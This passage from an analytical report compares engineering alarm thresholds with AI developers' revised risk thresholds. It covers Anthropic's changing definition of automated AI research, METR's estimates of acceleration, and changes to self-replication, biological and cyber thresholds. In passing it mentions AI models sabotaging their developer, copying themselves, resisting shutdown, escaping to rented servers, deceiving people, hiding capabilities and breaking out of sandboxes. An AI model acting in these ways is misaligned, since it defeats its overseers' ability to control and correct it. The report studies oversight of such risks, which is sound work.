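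To get a best estimate rather than an upper limit, statisticians start from a prior, a description of what they believed before they sampled. One common prior, meant to assume no knowledge, leads to an estimate of 30 real hazards among the 9,000 suppressed alarms, and another leads to 15. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such priors can give conflicting results. It says "It is better to be candid than conservative" and recommends putting everything already known into the prior.

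That advice suits a doctor who has good evidence from similar operations. It is riskier for a revised alarm, because much of what people think they know beforehand is that the suppressed alarms are false, and the audit is supposed to test that belief. The crews at Fort Totten would have started with a very optimistic prior. A reviewer who uses a prior should publish it next to the upper limit, so that others can see how much of the reassurance comes from the sample.

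### Checking on data that the designers did not use

Designers who have seen the test cases can fit the criterion to them, even without meaning to. If they place a threshold just below the lowest-scoring of three known faults, it detects all three by construction. But the next real fault, if it comes from the same population, has a one in four chance of scoring lower than all three and going undetected. With n known faults, the chance is 1 in (n + 1).

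The Army avoided the worst of this by setting its threshold well below the lowest reading. But it had used all three Red bearings to choose the threshold, so none was left to check it. If there are enough known positives, the simplest protection is to set some aside before design begins. They should come from different machines, because readings from one bearing resemble each other and would make the check too easy. When there are only a few, engineers can leave out one case at a time, set the threshold from the rest, and see whether it detects the omitted case. In the Army's case, a threshold set just under the two highest readings would have missed the Red bearing at 40.4 g.

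A set of reserved cases provides an independent test only once. If the revised criterion fails on them and the designers adjust it until it passes, the criterion has been fitted to those cases, and the next check needs new ones.

### Leaving room for instrument error

A criterion can pass all these tests and still fire too late if a sensor has drifted. Nuclear plant engineers protect against this by leaving a margin between the setpoint and the analytical limit, the value at which their accident analysis assumes the trip happens. The analytical limit is more cautious than the safety limit, beyond which damage becomes possible.

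Suppose that the reactor must trip before the water in a steam generator falls below 20 per cent of the gauge's range. The gauge has three independent random errors, with standard deviations of 0.5 points from calibration, 0.75 from drift and 1.0 from changes in temperature. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.5² + 0.75² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.35 points

If the combined error follows a bell curve, then 2.5 per cent of the time the true level is more than about 2.6 points (1.96 × 1.35) below the reading. A setpoint of 22.6 per cent therefore leaves a 2.5 per cent chance that the water is already below 20 per cent when the trip occurs.

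Regulators and plant owners sometimes disagree about what that chance should be. In 2014 the NRC published a draft guide on setpoints, and the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, objected that the draft wrongly required a margin that allowed only a 2.5 per cent probability of exceeding the analytical limit. If the permitted probability were 5 per cent, the setpoint in the example could fall to 22.2 per cent. At a plant where the level sometimes dips to 22.4 per cent in normal operation, the higher setpoint would cause trips that the lower one would avoid.

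A plant can also lower the setpoint without accepting more risk if it improves the measurement. If a steadier gauge halves the drift, the combined error falls to 1.18 points, and a setpoint of 22.3 per cent gives the same protection as 22.6 per cent did. Lowering the setpoint only because the trips are a nuisance uses up the margin, and the plant will look no different until a drifting gauge coincides with a real loss of water.

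Plants had to report drift, and the large number of reports led the NRC to consider it as a general safety issue. The agency noted that the reporting requirement also gives owners some incentive to reduce drift or allow for it.

Engineers can account for instrument error by repeating the replay with every reading shifted by the full error allowance in the direction that makes the hazard harder to detect. If the revised criterion then misses hazards it detected before, it depends on instruments being more accurate than they are.

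### Hazards with few recorded examples

Some hazards have happened only once or never, so no archive could supply 59 examples. Engineers then have to use physical models, precursors (earlier, milder stages of the same damage) and artificial faults. *Validation of Helicopter Gear Condition Indicators Using Seeded Fault Tests* (Dempsey and Brandon, 2013) describes a planned programme that combines these methods for gears in the nose gearbox of the Apache helicopter.

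The researchers based the test on gears that had failed in service. The production gears did not suit NASA's test rig, and building a new rig and buying 46 sets of the real gears would have cost too much. They therefore asked the helicopter's manufacturer to design substitutes with the same material, gear ratio and contact stress. A computer model of gear failure helped identify a design that would probably develop pitting within 100 hours. They planned to overload the gears until they wore out, rather than machine a defect into them, so that the damage would grow much as it does in flight. The rig used the same monitoring unit as the helicopter, and technicians would photograph the teeth at intervals to record how far the pitting had spread.

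Under the plan, a gear counted as failed once at least two teeth had progressive pitting, long before it would break. Detecting a precursor leaves time to act, and more advanced damage often produces a stronger signal. *Characterizing Surface-damage Progression of Spur Gears with Vibration and Oil Data* found that some indicators had a correlation of more than 80 per cent with the damage visible in images. But detecting a precursor gives no protection when the damage develops too quickly. The Army reviews hanger-bearing data every 25 hours, so a failure like the one in the rotor-control bearing, which took five hours, could begin and end between two reviews.

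Test rigs also differ from real machines. Dempsey and Brandon cite a comparison of Black Hawk helicopter oil-cooler bearings in which the indicator responded differently to damage on the aircraft than on the test stand. One possible reason is that vibration reaches the sensor through the surrounding metal, which strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. Engineers checked for this effect in the Apache gearbox by applying a known force and measuring the response on its housing. They did this once in a helicopter and once on a stand, and the results were consistent.

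A model can share a mistaken assumption with the criterion it is meant to test, or leave out the real cause of trouble, such as the noise at Nine Mile Point. Even one fault that develops by itself in service is therefore especially valuable. LaBerge, Ames and Dykas (2014) studied such faults in *Detection of Naturally Occurring Gear and Bearing Faults in a Helicopter Drivetrain*. The owner of a criterion should keep the damaged part and the complete readings, and test every later revision against them.

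The most serious problem with artificial faults is that they may be easier to detect than real ones. Airports have studied this in their X-ray screening. Screeners almost never see a real bomb or gun in luggage, so many airports use threat image projection, which inserts stored pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of passengers' bags and records how many the screener catches. In the European Union, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

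Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 working screeners to rate the realism of 600 of these images from one European airport, with at least 12 screeners rating each image. After correcting for their deliberate inclusion of extra missed images, the researchers found that screeners considered 34 per cent of the images unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object or lay at an odd angle. In others, it was somewhere no attacker would put it, such as on top of a small purse. Among weapons projected onto loose items in a tray, 65 per cent looked unrealistic, compared with 8 per cent of those projected into bags.

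Screeners at the airport caught 88 per cent of the projected weapons, but Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that this probably overestimates how many real ones they would catch. As a rough estimate, if the screeners caught every unrealistic image, all 12 misses in every 100 images would be among the 66 realistic ones, giving a detection rate of about 82 per cent for those. Even that may be too high for weapons that a real attacker has taken trouble to hide.

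The test is still useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on projected images also tend to do well in a separate certification test. Seeded faults can likewise be used to compare an old criterion with a revised one. If the new criterion catches fewer of the same faults, that is strong evidence of a loss, even if the faults are too easy. Equal scores are weaker evidence that nothing was lost, because two criteria that both catch every obvious fault may differ on subtle ones. This doubt also applies to tests on AI models in which researchers have planted a trait.

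Engineers can reduce the problem by seeding faults of graded severity, down to a level that the old criterion only sometimes detects, because differences between the old and revised criteria will appear there first. People who did not design the revision should choose the faults. Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest placing more of the projected weapons inside cluttered bags, where they look real, while keeping some in the open trays so that screeners still look there.

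## Anthropic's changing threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic has a threshold for recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better models, which help even more with the next ones, until the technology advances faster than people can test it and make it safe. Because there are no recorded cases of this hazard to test the threshold on, Anthropic has had to define it in words, and it has changed the wording four times since October 2024.

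Reviewers can still compare the versions by inventing clear cases and working out which versions each case would trigger. They can then do the same with Anthropic's own progress during 2026, the nearest thing to a real case so far.

### Five versions of the threshold

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and the company's web page of policy updates give most of the history.

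| Version | What crosses the threshold | Anthropic's reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model that can fully automate entry-level AI research, or dramatically accelerate "effective scaling" | Such a model could advance AI faster than anyone can assess the new risks, and might give early warning of automation in other sciences |
| 2.1, March 2025 | The same two abilities, as separate levels | To make clear which abilities call for safeguards beyond ASL-3 |
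| 3.0, February 2026 | AI that compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, with no entry-level test | Part of a complete rewrite, because one developer's pause could leave the least careful developers setting the pace |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Models that can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive price, or progress at double the rate expected without AI | Readers could take the 3.0 wording to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity |
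| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be double the fastest past rate, and further acceleration must seem likely | A flat or slowing rate should not count, even if it would be much slower without AI |

Effective scaling is growth in computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms, the methods that developers use to train models.

Versions 3.1 and 3.4 contain two tests, and meeting either crosses the threshold. The replacement test is met if Anthropic's models can do the work of all its research scientists and engineers for no more than five times what those people cost. The acceleration test is met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of progress and much of that doubling plausibly comes from AI doing the research.

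Only the acceleration test changed between versions 3.1 and 3.4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) compares progress with the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 adds a comparison with the fastest rate Anthropic has seen, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much. It also requires that a continuing trend "seems likely to lead" to greater acceleration, whereas 3.1 required only that it "could lead" to it. Because these changes add conditions, any case that meets the 3.4 test would also have met the 3.1 test.

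### The loss of the entry-level test

In version 2.0, Anthropic also stopped relying on tests named in advance, which it thought might miss new risks or be stricter than the real threshold. Instead, it required itself to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold, so doubt would count against the model.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold. It admitted, however, that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would have liked. It had noted the same difficulty with the previous model, Opus 4.5.

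If a model crossed the entry-level threshold, the policy required Anthropic to identify the main risks of misalignment, meaning that the model pursues goals its developers did not intend, and to explain how it had reduced them. Opus 4.6 did not trigger this requirement, but Anthropic still did much of what it called for by publishing a report on the model's sabotage risk. The company had promised such a report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

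Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the entry-level test, and two other thresholds replaced it. One covers models that staff rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive systems, and that could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic results later on. This threshold appears in version 3.1 but not in that version's list of changes, so it must date from 3.0. It is a natural successor to the entry-level test because Anthropic had explained, in a note on version 2.2, that the main danger at that level was a model sabotaging the company from inside. The new threshold describes that danger directly, whereas the old one used a junior researcher's skills as a proxy for it. The new threshold also requires only a plausible risk, so it should be reached early.

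The other successor, the threshold for automated research, is far higher than the old one. It concerns the work of large, top-tier research teams, and no threshold remains between a junior researcher and the whole staff. Anthropic concedes in both 3.1 and 3.4 that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements. The entry-level test was one such earlier threshold, though it proved hard to measure.

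The burden of proof also moved. In 3.1 and 3.4, a model crosses the threshold "if we determine that" it meets one of the tests. If the evidence is unclear, Anthropic makes no determination and the alarm isn't triggered, though unclear evidence should have triggered it under 2.0 and 2.1.

An outside review by METR (2026) soon found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed staff about their use of the model, but METR thought the answers provided little evidence about risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are poor at estimating how much AI helps them. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated. The old entry-level test might have given warning of such an acceleration.

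### What doubling the rate means

Versions 3.1 and 3.4 share a worked example. Suppose that in an ordinary year computing power grows 3 times and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so effective scale grows 9 times. Two such years multiply it by 81, because progress compounds. Doubling the rate of progress therefore means growth of about 81 times in one year, not 18 times. In general, if effective scale normally grows g times a year and now grows G times, then

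speed-up = log G ÷ log g.

For 81 and 9 this gives 2.

The example makes the threshold look easier to reach than it is. AI that writes code and designs experiments mainly improves algorithms. If computing power keeps growing threefold a year, algorithms have to improve 27-fold in a year for effective scale to grow 81-fold. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, AI would have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the overall pace. If it only doubled the algorithmic pace, effective scale would grow 27-fold in a year, which is 1.5 times the original overall pace.

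The policy also distinguishes the rate of progress from researchers' productivity, because doubling the input does not necessarily double the progress. Anthropic described this clarification in 3.1 as a minor update that did not significantly change the policy's substance. In practice, the two measures differ widely. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculates that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if the new code was as good as the old. Others at METR disagree with him. By October, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR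 estimated that model progress had sped up by a factor of about 2. If the threshold in 3.0 is read as referring to productivity, Anthropic would probably have crossed it by the summer.

### Four scenarios

Suppose effective scale grew ninefold a year before AI contributed much. The following scenarios show the difference between the two comparisons that Anthropic has used. In the last scenario, the company leaves its AI researchers idle because they are too expensive.

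| Scenario | Yearly growth without AI | Observed yearly growth | Speed-up over the no-AI rate | Speed-up over the past rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles the observed rate | 9× | 81× | 2 | 2 |
| AI doubles progress, but other slowdowns keep the observed rate flat | 3× | 9× | 2 | 1 |
| Compute alone doubles the rate | 81× | 81× | 1 | 2 |
| AI can replace all researchers at ten times their cost | 9× | 9× | 1 | 1 |

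Version 3.0 used the comparison with the past, 3.1 the comparison with the no-AI rate, and 3.4 both. The verdicts follow from that.

| Scenario | 2.0 and 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles the observed rate | Fires | Fires | Fires | Fires, if further acceleration seems likely |
| AI doubles progress, observed rate flat | Unclear | Silent | Probably fires | Silent |
| Compute alone doubles the rate | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
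| AI can replace all researchers at ten times their cost | Fires | Unclear | Silent, unless Anthropic expects a doubling | Silent, unless Anthropic expects a doubling |

All the versions agree on the clearest case, provided that a doubling counts as "dramatic" in 2.0 and 2.1. They also all exclude acceleration that comes from more compute, because each covers only acceleration that AI itself causes. This is reasonable, since buying more chips does not by itself start a loop in which models improve their successors. But Anthropic must then work out why progress sped up, and there are usually several possible causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Such an invention can speed up progress without any automation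 of research.

The flat-rate case is unclear under the older versions because they covered a model able to "cause" dramatic "acceleration". In this case, the model causes progress to be twice as fast as it would be without AI, but the observed rate does not accelerate. The entry-level test might have been met anyway, since a model that useful could perhaps do a junior researcher's job. However, a good assistant can speed up a team without being able to replace anyone in it.

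The replacement test no longer detects a model that could replace every researcher but only at a high price. As Anthropic summarises it, the entry-level test had no price limit, so such a model would have crossed it at any cost. Since version 3.1, a model can meet the replacement test only if it costs no more than five times as much as the staff it replaces. The limit is sensible because a company will not speed up its research with workers it cannot afford. But a model that costs ten times as much as the staff would come within the limit if its running cost halved, and the replacement test does not take expected price falls into account. Anthropic would have to rely on the acceleration test and predict that cheaper AI researchers will double its progress. A government that stole the model might also be willing to pay ten times the normal wage.

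### A speed-up hidden by other slowdowns

Anthropic deliberately excluded the flat-rate case. People discussing version 3.1 had asked whether the threshold would be crossed if overall progress were constant or slowing but much faster than it would be without AI. In version 3.4, Anthropic answered that it would not. It intends the threshold to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and if other factors keep offsetting AI's contribution, there could be a strong argument for expecting the present trend to continue.

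The case for comparing progress with the past rate is stronger than Anthropic makes it. The danger of fast progress is that safety work falls behind, and a steady rate leaves safety researchers as much time per model generation as before. A criterion tied to the past is also easier for outsiders to check. Anyone with the benchmark scores can compare this year with earlier years, but nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have moved in 2026 without its own models.

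The objection is that the alarm gives no warning while the danger builds up. In the flat-rate scenario, AI has doubled progress and something else, perhaps a shortage of chips or data, has halved it. If the shortage ends, growth jumps from 9 times a year to 81 times with no change in the models. The alarm then fires only after the acceleration has begun.

Anthropic can reply that the threshold also covers an expected doubling, so if it foresees the end of the shortage, it should treat the threshold as already crossed. This answers the objection in principle, but 3.4 does not specify how likely the doubling must be or how far ahead to look. A company that gave the shortage a 40 per cent chance of ending within two years could defend treating the threshold as crossed or as not crossed. The forecast also depends on an estimate of how much AI is contributing, and staff have little reason to make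 one while the rate is flat. Forecasting also does not help with slowdowns that end without warning.

Anthropic acknowledged in a share-offering document that it had not always identified a significant acceleration immediately and might fail to recognise one in time in future, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which draws on TechCrunch's coverage. This suggests caution, because an acceleration is harder to foresee than to notice after it has happened.

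The exclusion also does not account for theft. At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers be able to show that even well-resourced states could not do catastrophic harm with a stolen model. A thief with plenty of chips would not face Anthropic's shortage and might get the full benefit of the model at once. The speed-up over the no-AI rate is a better indicator of that danger than the observed rate, which can be misleading.

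A separate warning level would keep most of the benefits of both positions. Anthropic could leave the full threshold as it is and publish its estimate of the speed-up over the no-AI rate. If the estimated speed-up reached twofold while the observed rate stayed flat, the company would have to name the factors holding progress back, monitor them, and prepare the safeguards.

### What Anthropic reported in 2026

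Anthropic's August risk report was the first real test of the 3.4 wording. The public version described AI as speeding up research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

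METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

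Anthropic and METR had similar numbers, and the wording of the threshold explains much of the remaining difference. Under 3.4, Anthropic has to observe or expect the doubling itself, and "plausible" applies only to its cause. If a plausible doubling had been enough, Anthropic's private assessment would have crossed the threshold in August.

Anthropic did not find a sustained doubling in September either. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety report published with the model) gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, which does not rule out a doubling, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the newsletter writer thezvi. The later card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times.

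In its November share-offering document, Anthropic warned investors that it might soon reach the threshold. According to UA.News, it also said that it had not identified any current model that exceeded the threshold and was still evaluating the data. Because 3.4 counts expected progress, the difference between saying that it may soon reach the threshold and saying that it expects to could decide whether the alarm has fired. The policy gives no probability separating the two.

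That same month Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, which METR and the UK AI Security Institute had tested beforehand, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic again decided that the model did not cross the threshold. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects that METR had just estimated a speed-up of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. He concedes that the estimate was for a later internal model but considers the two close in capability.

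His complaint points to a mismatch between the threshold and the system card. A system card covers one model, while the acceleration test concerns the whole company's progress, including its unreleased models. Anthropic could truthfully report that a released model had not doubled its progress while a stronger internal model was doing so. The policy partly covers this case. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research than those already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. That deadline also starts only when Anthropic makes the determination.

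### METR's findings

METR worked on its own estimate from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR had access to data on training and computing power and to the results of unreleased models. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. It relied heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number.

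METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's estimates vary a good deal.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (range 1.3 to 3) |
| Anthropic's index, including unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 card, without the newest models | 1.7 |
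| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from other companies included | 1.4 |

The last two rows come from *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The figure of 1.4 matters because the policy refers to progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" without specifying whose. Anthropic was well below the threshold if the phrase means the whole field's capabilities, but very close to it if it means those of Anthropic's own models.

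METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, which rules out the compute scenario. It attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI, although with great uncertainty, and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Researchers still used the models mainly as assistants, so the replacement test was far from being met even though the acceleration test nearly was. The Indian Express reports that METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

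The evidence has serious limits. The index measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at other work. METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make any later year look fast. Version 3.4 guards against this by requiring comparison with the fastest extended rate on record. But Infobae notes that the estimate may prove too low if automating further research tasks speeds up progress again. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent this over the next 12 months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times.

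Outsiders cannot check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also mentions some disagreement within METR's team. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a company analysis that would cover where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy.

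This is much weaker than with the earthquake rule, where anyone with a recording can recalculate the result, but it is better than having only Anthropic's public figure. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. It also published a less reassuring conclusion than Anthropic's own.

### Had Anthropic crossed the threshold?

According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra thought the threshold had apparently been crossed. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own reading of her colleagues' report. Whether the threshold has been crossed depends on what the policy means by the rate "in the absence of significant AI contributions".

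On a strict reading, it means the rate at which Anthropic would be progressing now without AI but with everything else unchanged. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a speed-up from 1 to 1.9, the other factors alone would have raised the rate to about 1.18 (1 + 0.2 × 0.9). AI would then have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.6 (1.9 ÷ 1.18). With the same 80 per cent share, the observed rate would have to reach nearly 2.7 times the old one before AI had doubled progress on this reading.

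On a looser reading, the rate without AI is what Anthropic would have predicted from its earlier trend. The speed-up is then 1.9, just short of the threshold. The text gives this reading some support, because Anthropic separately requires that the doubling be plausibly due to AI. On the strict reading, that condition would add almost nothing, since progress at double the no-AI rate must already be due to AI.

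The measurement is too imprecise to show reliably whether the speed-up is above or below a threshold of exactly 2. If the 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is treated as a rough guide to probability, there is about a 40 per cent chance that the true speed-up on the index was above 2. Anthropic's August estimate of slightly less than 2 had the same problem, because an error far smaller than the interval would have moved it to the other side of the threshold.

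Anthropic could leave a margin for this error, as nuclear engineers do with their setpoints. The upper end of METR's interval is about 1.47 times its central estimate. If that proportion is typical, Anthropic could be 97.5 per cent confident that the true speed-up is below 2 only if the measured speed-up were below 1.36 (2 ÷ 1.47). An alarm set at 1.36 would have gone off at the September figure of at least 1.5. It would also produce more false alarms, so it would be better used to trigger preparation and outside review than to halt development.

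The indicator is late as well as imprecise, because benchmarks measure what the latest models can do, and those models are the product of earlier research. thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3* quotes Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. According to the card, Anthropic interviewed the staff involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. That test covered past research, so the effect of using Mythos Preview for research would appear only months later, in the models it helped to build. An alarm based on benchmarks could therefore come late, like the trip at Nine Mile Point.

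Applying the older versions of the threshold to the same record suggests where the warning was lost. Anthropic could hardly rule out that its models met the entry-level test in February, and the models improved a lot afterward, so under the old burden of proof the test should have triggered by the summer at the latest. Version 3.0 would have come close to triggering in October, since METR found as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025, although 3.0 used an earlier period for comparison. Under 3.1 and 3.4, the result depends on how one phrase is read and on an estimate that most people cannot check.

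This does not prove that 3.4 missed the hazard. METR agreed that the July models were low in risk, and an alarm in the spring might have come long before any danger. But the threshold is supposed to allow time for work such as security against the best-resourced states, which Anthropic plans as a set of "moonshot" research projects. Crossing it would also have had immediate effects. Anthropic must submit a heavily redacted risk report to outside review if it covers models past the threshold, and if the company has a clear lead over its competitors, it must delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic was under no obligation to submit the August report to outside review when METR reviewed it.

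## Revised thresholds for self-replication, biological and cyber capability

Anthropic and METR could at least quantify the acceleration of AI research. Most other AI thresholds describe an ability in words, and developers have revised several of those too, including the ones for models that can copy themselves, help make new biological or chemical weapons, or carry out cyberattacks. To check each revision, a reviewer needs to know what would trigger the old threshold, what the new one leaves out, and what evidence supports leaving it out.

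### Self-replication becomes a checkpoint

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, automatically required stronger safeguards for any model that reached its threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses almost the same term for a model that can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire the resources to keep running. The developer of such a model might no longer be able to switch it off. In October 2024 Anthropic turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", which calls for more tests and faster preparation of safeguards but does not yet require the safeguards themselves.

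This revision weakened the required action but did not change detection, because the new checkpoint is set at the same level as the old threshold and is triggered by the same models. Anthropic explained that it had first included the threshold to have some trigger while it worked out what the threats were. It now believed that these abilities, at the levels it had originally considered, did not call for the ASL-3 standard. That is plausible, since a model that can copy itself clumsily may be easy to find and shut down. But Anthropic's changelog cites no supporting test and names no model that had reached the old threshold. Anthropic relied on an argument about the hazard, whereas EPRI compared its earthquake rule with records of real damage.

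A checkpoint is useful only if models are tested against it often enough. In the same revision, Anthropic moved its full assessments from every three months of accumulated improvements to every six, or to every fourfold increase in effective computing power if that came first. Anthropic said the three-month schedule had led teams to test often at the expense of testing well, but under the new schedule a model that crossed the checkpoint soon after an assessment could go unnoticed for longer. Anthropic also dropped a fixed sixfold buffer from its testing method, because it thought the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

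Anthropic later removed the checkpoint. Version 3.1 of its policy has four thresholds, none for self-replication, and version 3.4 has the same four. The changelog does not mention the removal. Its entry for version 3.0 calls that version a comprehensive rewrite and links to a separate summary.

The closest remaining threshold is the one for sabotage, which Anthropic has since renamed "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". Its current wording applies only to models that people rely on heavily, so it might not cover a model that had escaped to rented servers, even though that model would have the ability described in 2023.

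OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. It split its old "model autonomy" category into three parts and kept only self-improvement as a Tracked Category, with thresholds and required safeguards. Self-replication and long-range autonomy became Research Categories, which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It judged that it did not yet understand self-replication and long-range autonomy well enough to track them.

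OpenAI's definition of self-replication also excludes any case in which the model uses an ability from a Tracked Category. If a model hacked its way onto other computers, OpenAI would therefore count that as cyber capability. This avoids counting one risk twice, but the cyber threshold then has to detect any escape that involves hacking.

### Biology: from helping a team to replacing a specialist

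Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, for models that help people with basic technical training, has not changed since version 3.1 of the policy. The higher one concerns new kinds of weapon, and Anthropic rewrote it on 26 May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". The July version kept the new wording.

Under the old wording, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make and use weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Under the new wording, the model must be able to replace the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to weapons whose harm would be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. With the model's help, a well-resourced team must be able to complete all the work, from design to use, that would otherwise require recruiting one of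 a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic's example of a well-resourced team is a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities.

The revision therefore raised the required level of help and lowered the required level of harm, as four imaginary models show.

| What the model can do | Possible harm | Before May 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the specialist | Far beyond COVID-19 | Fires | Fires |
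| Replace the specialist | Similar to COVID-19 | Silent | Fires |
| Help significantly, but the team still needs the specialist | Far beyond COVID-19 | Fires | Silent |
| Help significantly, but the team still needs the specialist | Similar to COVID-19 | Silent | Silent |

Two other changes make the threshold easier to cross. A richer and better trained team needs less help from the model, so a weaker model may be enough. Anthropic also fixed the baseline at what the team could have done with the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed date, evaluators might compare each model with the one before it and find only a small improvement, much as NASA came to accept O-ring erosion. OpenAI's biological threshold for novices also has a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021.

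The users no longer covered are mainly teams that already have a leading specialist. A model could make their work much faster without crossing the threshold, because it would not be filling in for a specialist they lacked. Some of these teams may belong to governments, and in March 2025 Anthropic had added a threshold for models that substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. OpenAI's highest biological threshold still covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, so a model useful only to experts could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

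Anthropic seems to reason that a team without the right specialist will fail however much help it gets with the easier parts. If so, alarms about models that give only that kind of help were false. The argument is sensible, but the changelog contains no evidence for it beyond the phrase about the threat model. Risk may also rise gradually, because teams with a specialist can fail too, and a model that improves their chances adds to the danger before it can replace the specialist.

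The new wording is also hard to test, because nobody can safely run the whole process to see whether a model makes it possible. Evaluators have to test parts of it and infer the rest. Suppose they divide it into four parts and recognise a capable model 90 per cent of the time on each. If they require a clear success on all four, and their errors are independent, they will recognise a capable model only 66 per cent of the time (0.90⁴). They could avoid much of this loss by concentrating on the part for which a team needs the specialist.

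Failing to detect that a model has crossed the higher threshold would make less difference at Anthropic than the wording suggests, because a model above the lower threshold already has the ASL-3 protections. Above the higher threshold, the company plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advise policymakers on them. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry go much further and include security against well-resourced attackers, but the company does not promise to follow them if other developers do not.

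Under the new wording, Anthropic could find that a model significantly helps well-resourced teams and still correctly conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold. Before May, the same finding would have meant that the model had crossed the threshold if the weapons were destructive enough.

### Cyber: two readings of one table

OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity covers models that remove the bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. A model can cross it by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting important security flaws. OpenAI then requires tighter security, protection against misuse before an outside release, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use.

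According to Fortune (2026), these misalignment safeguards should prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. Only the cyber category triggers them, as the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out in a critique of the 2025 revision. The post also expressed moderate worry about the thresholds, especially the one for cyber.

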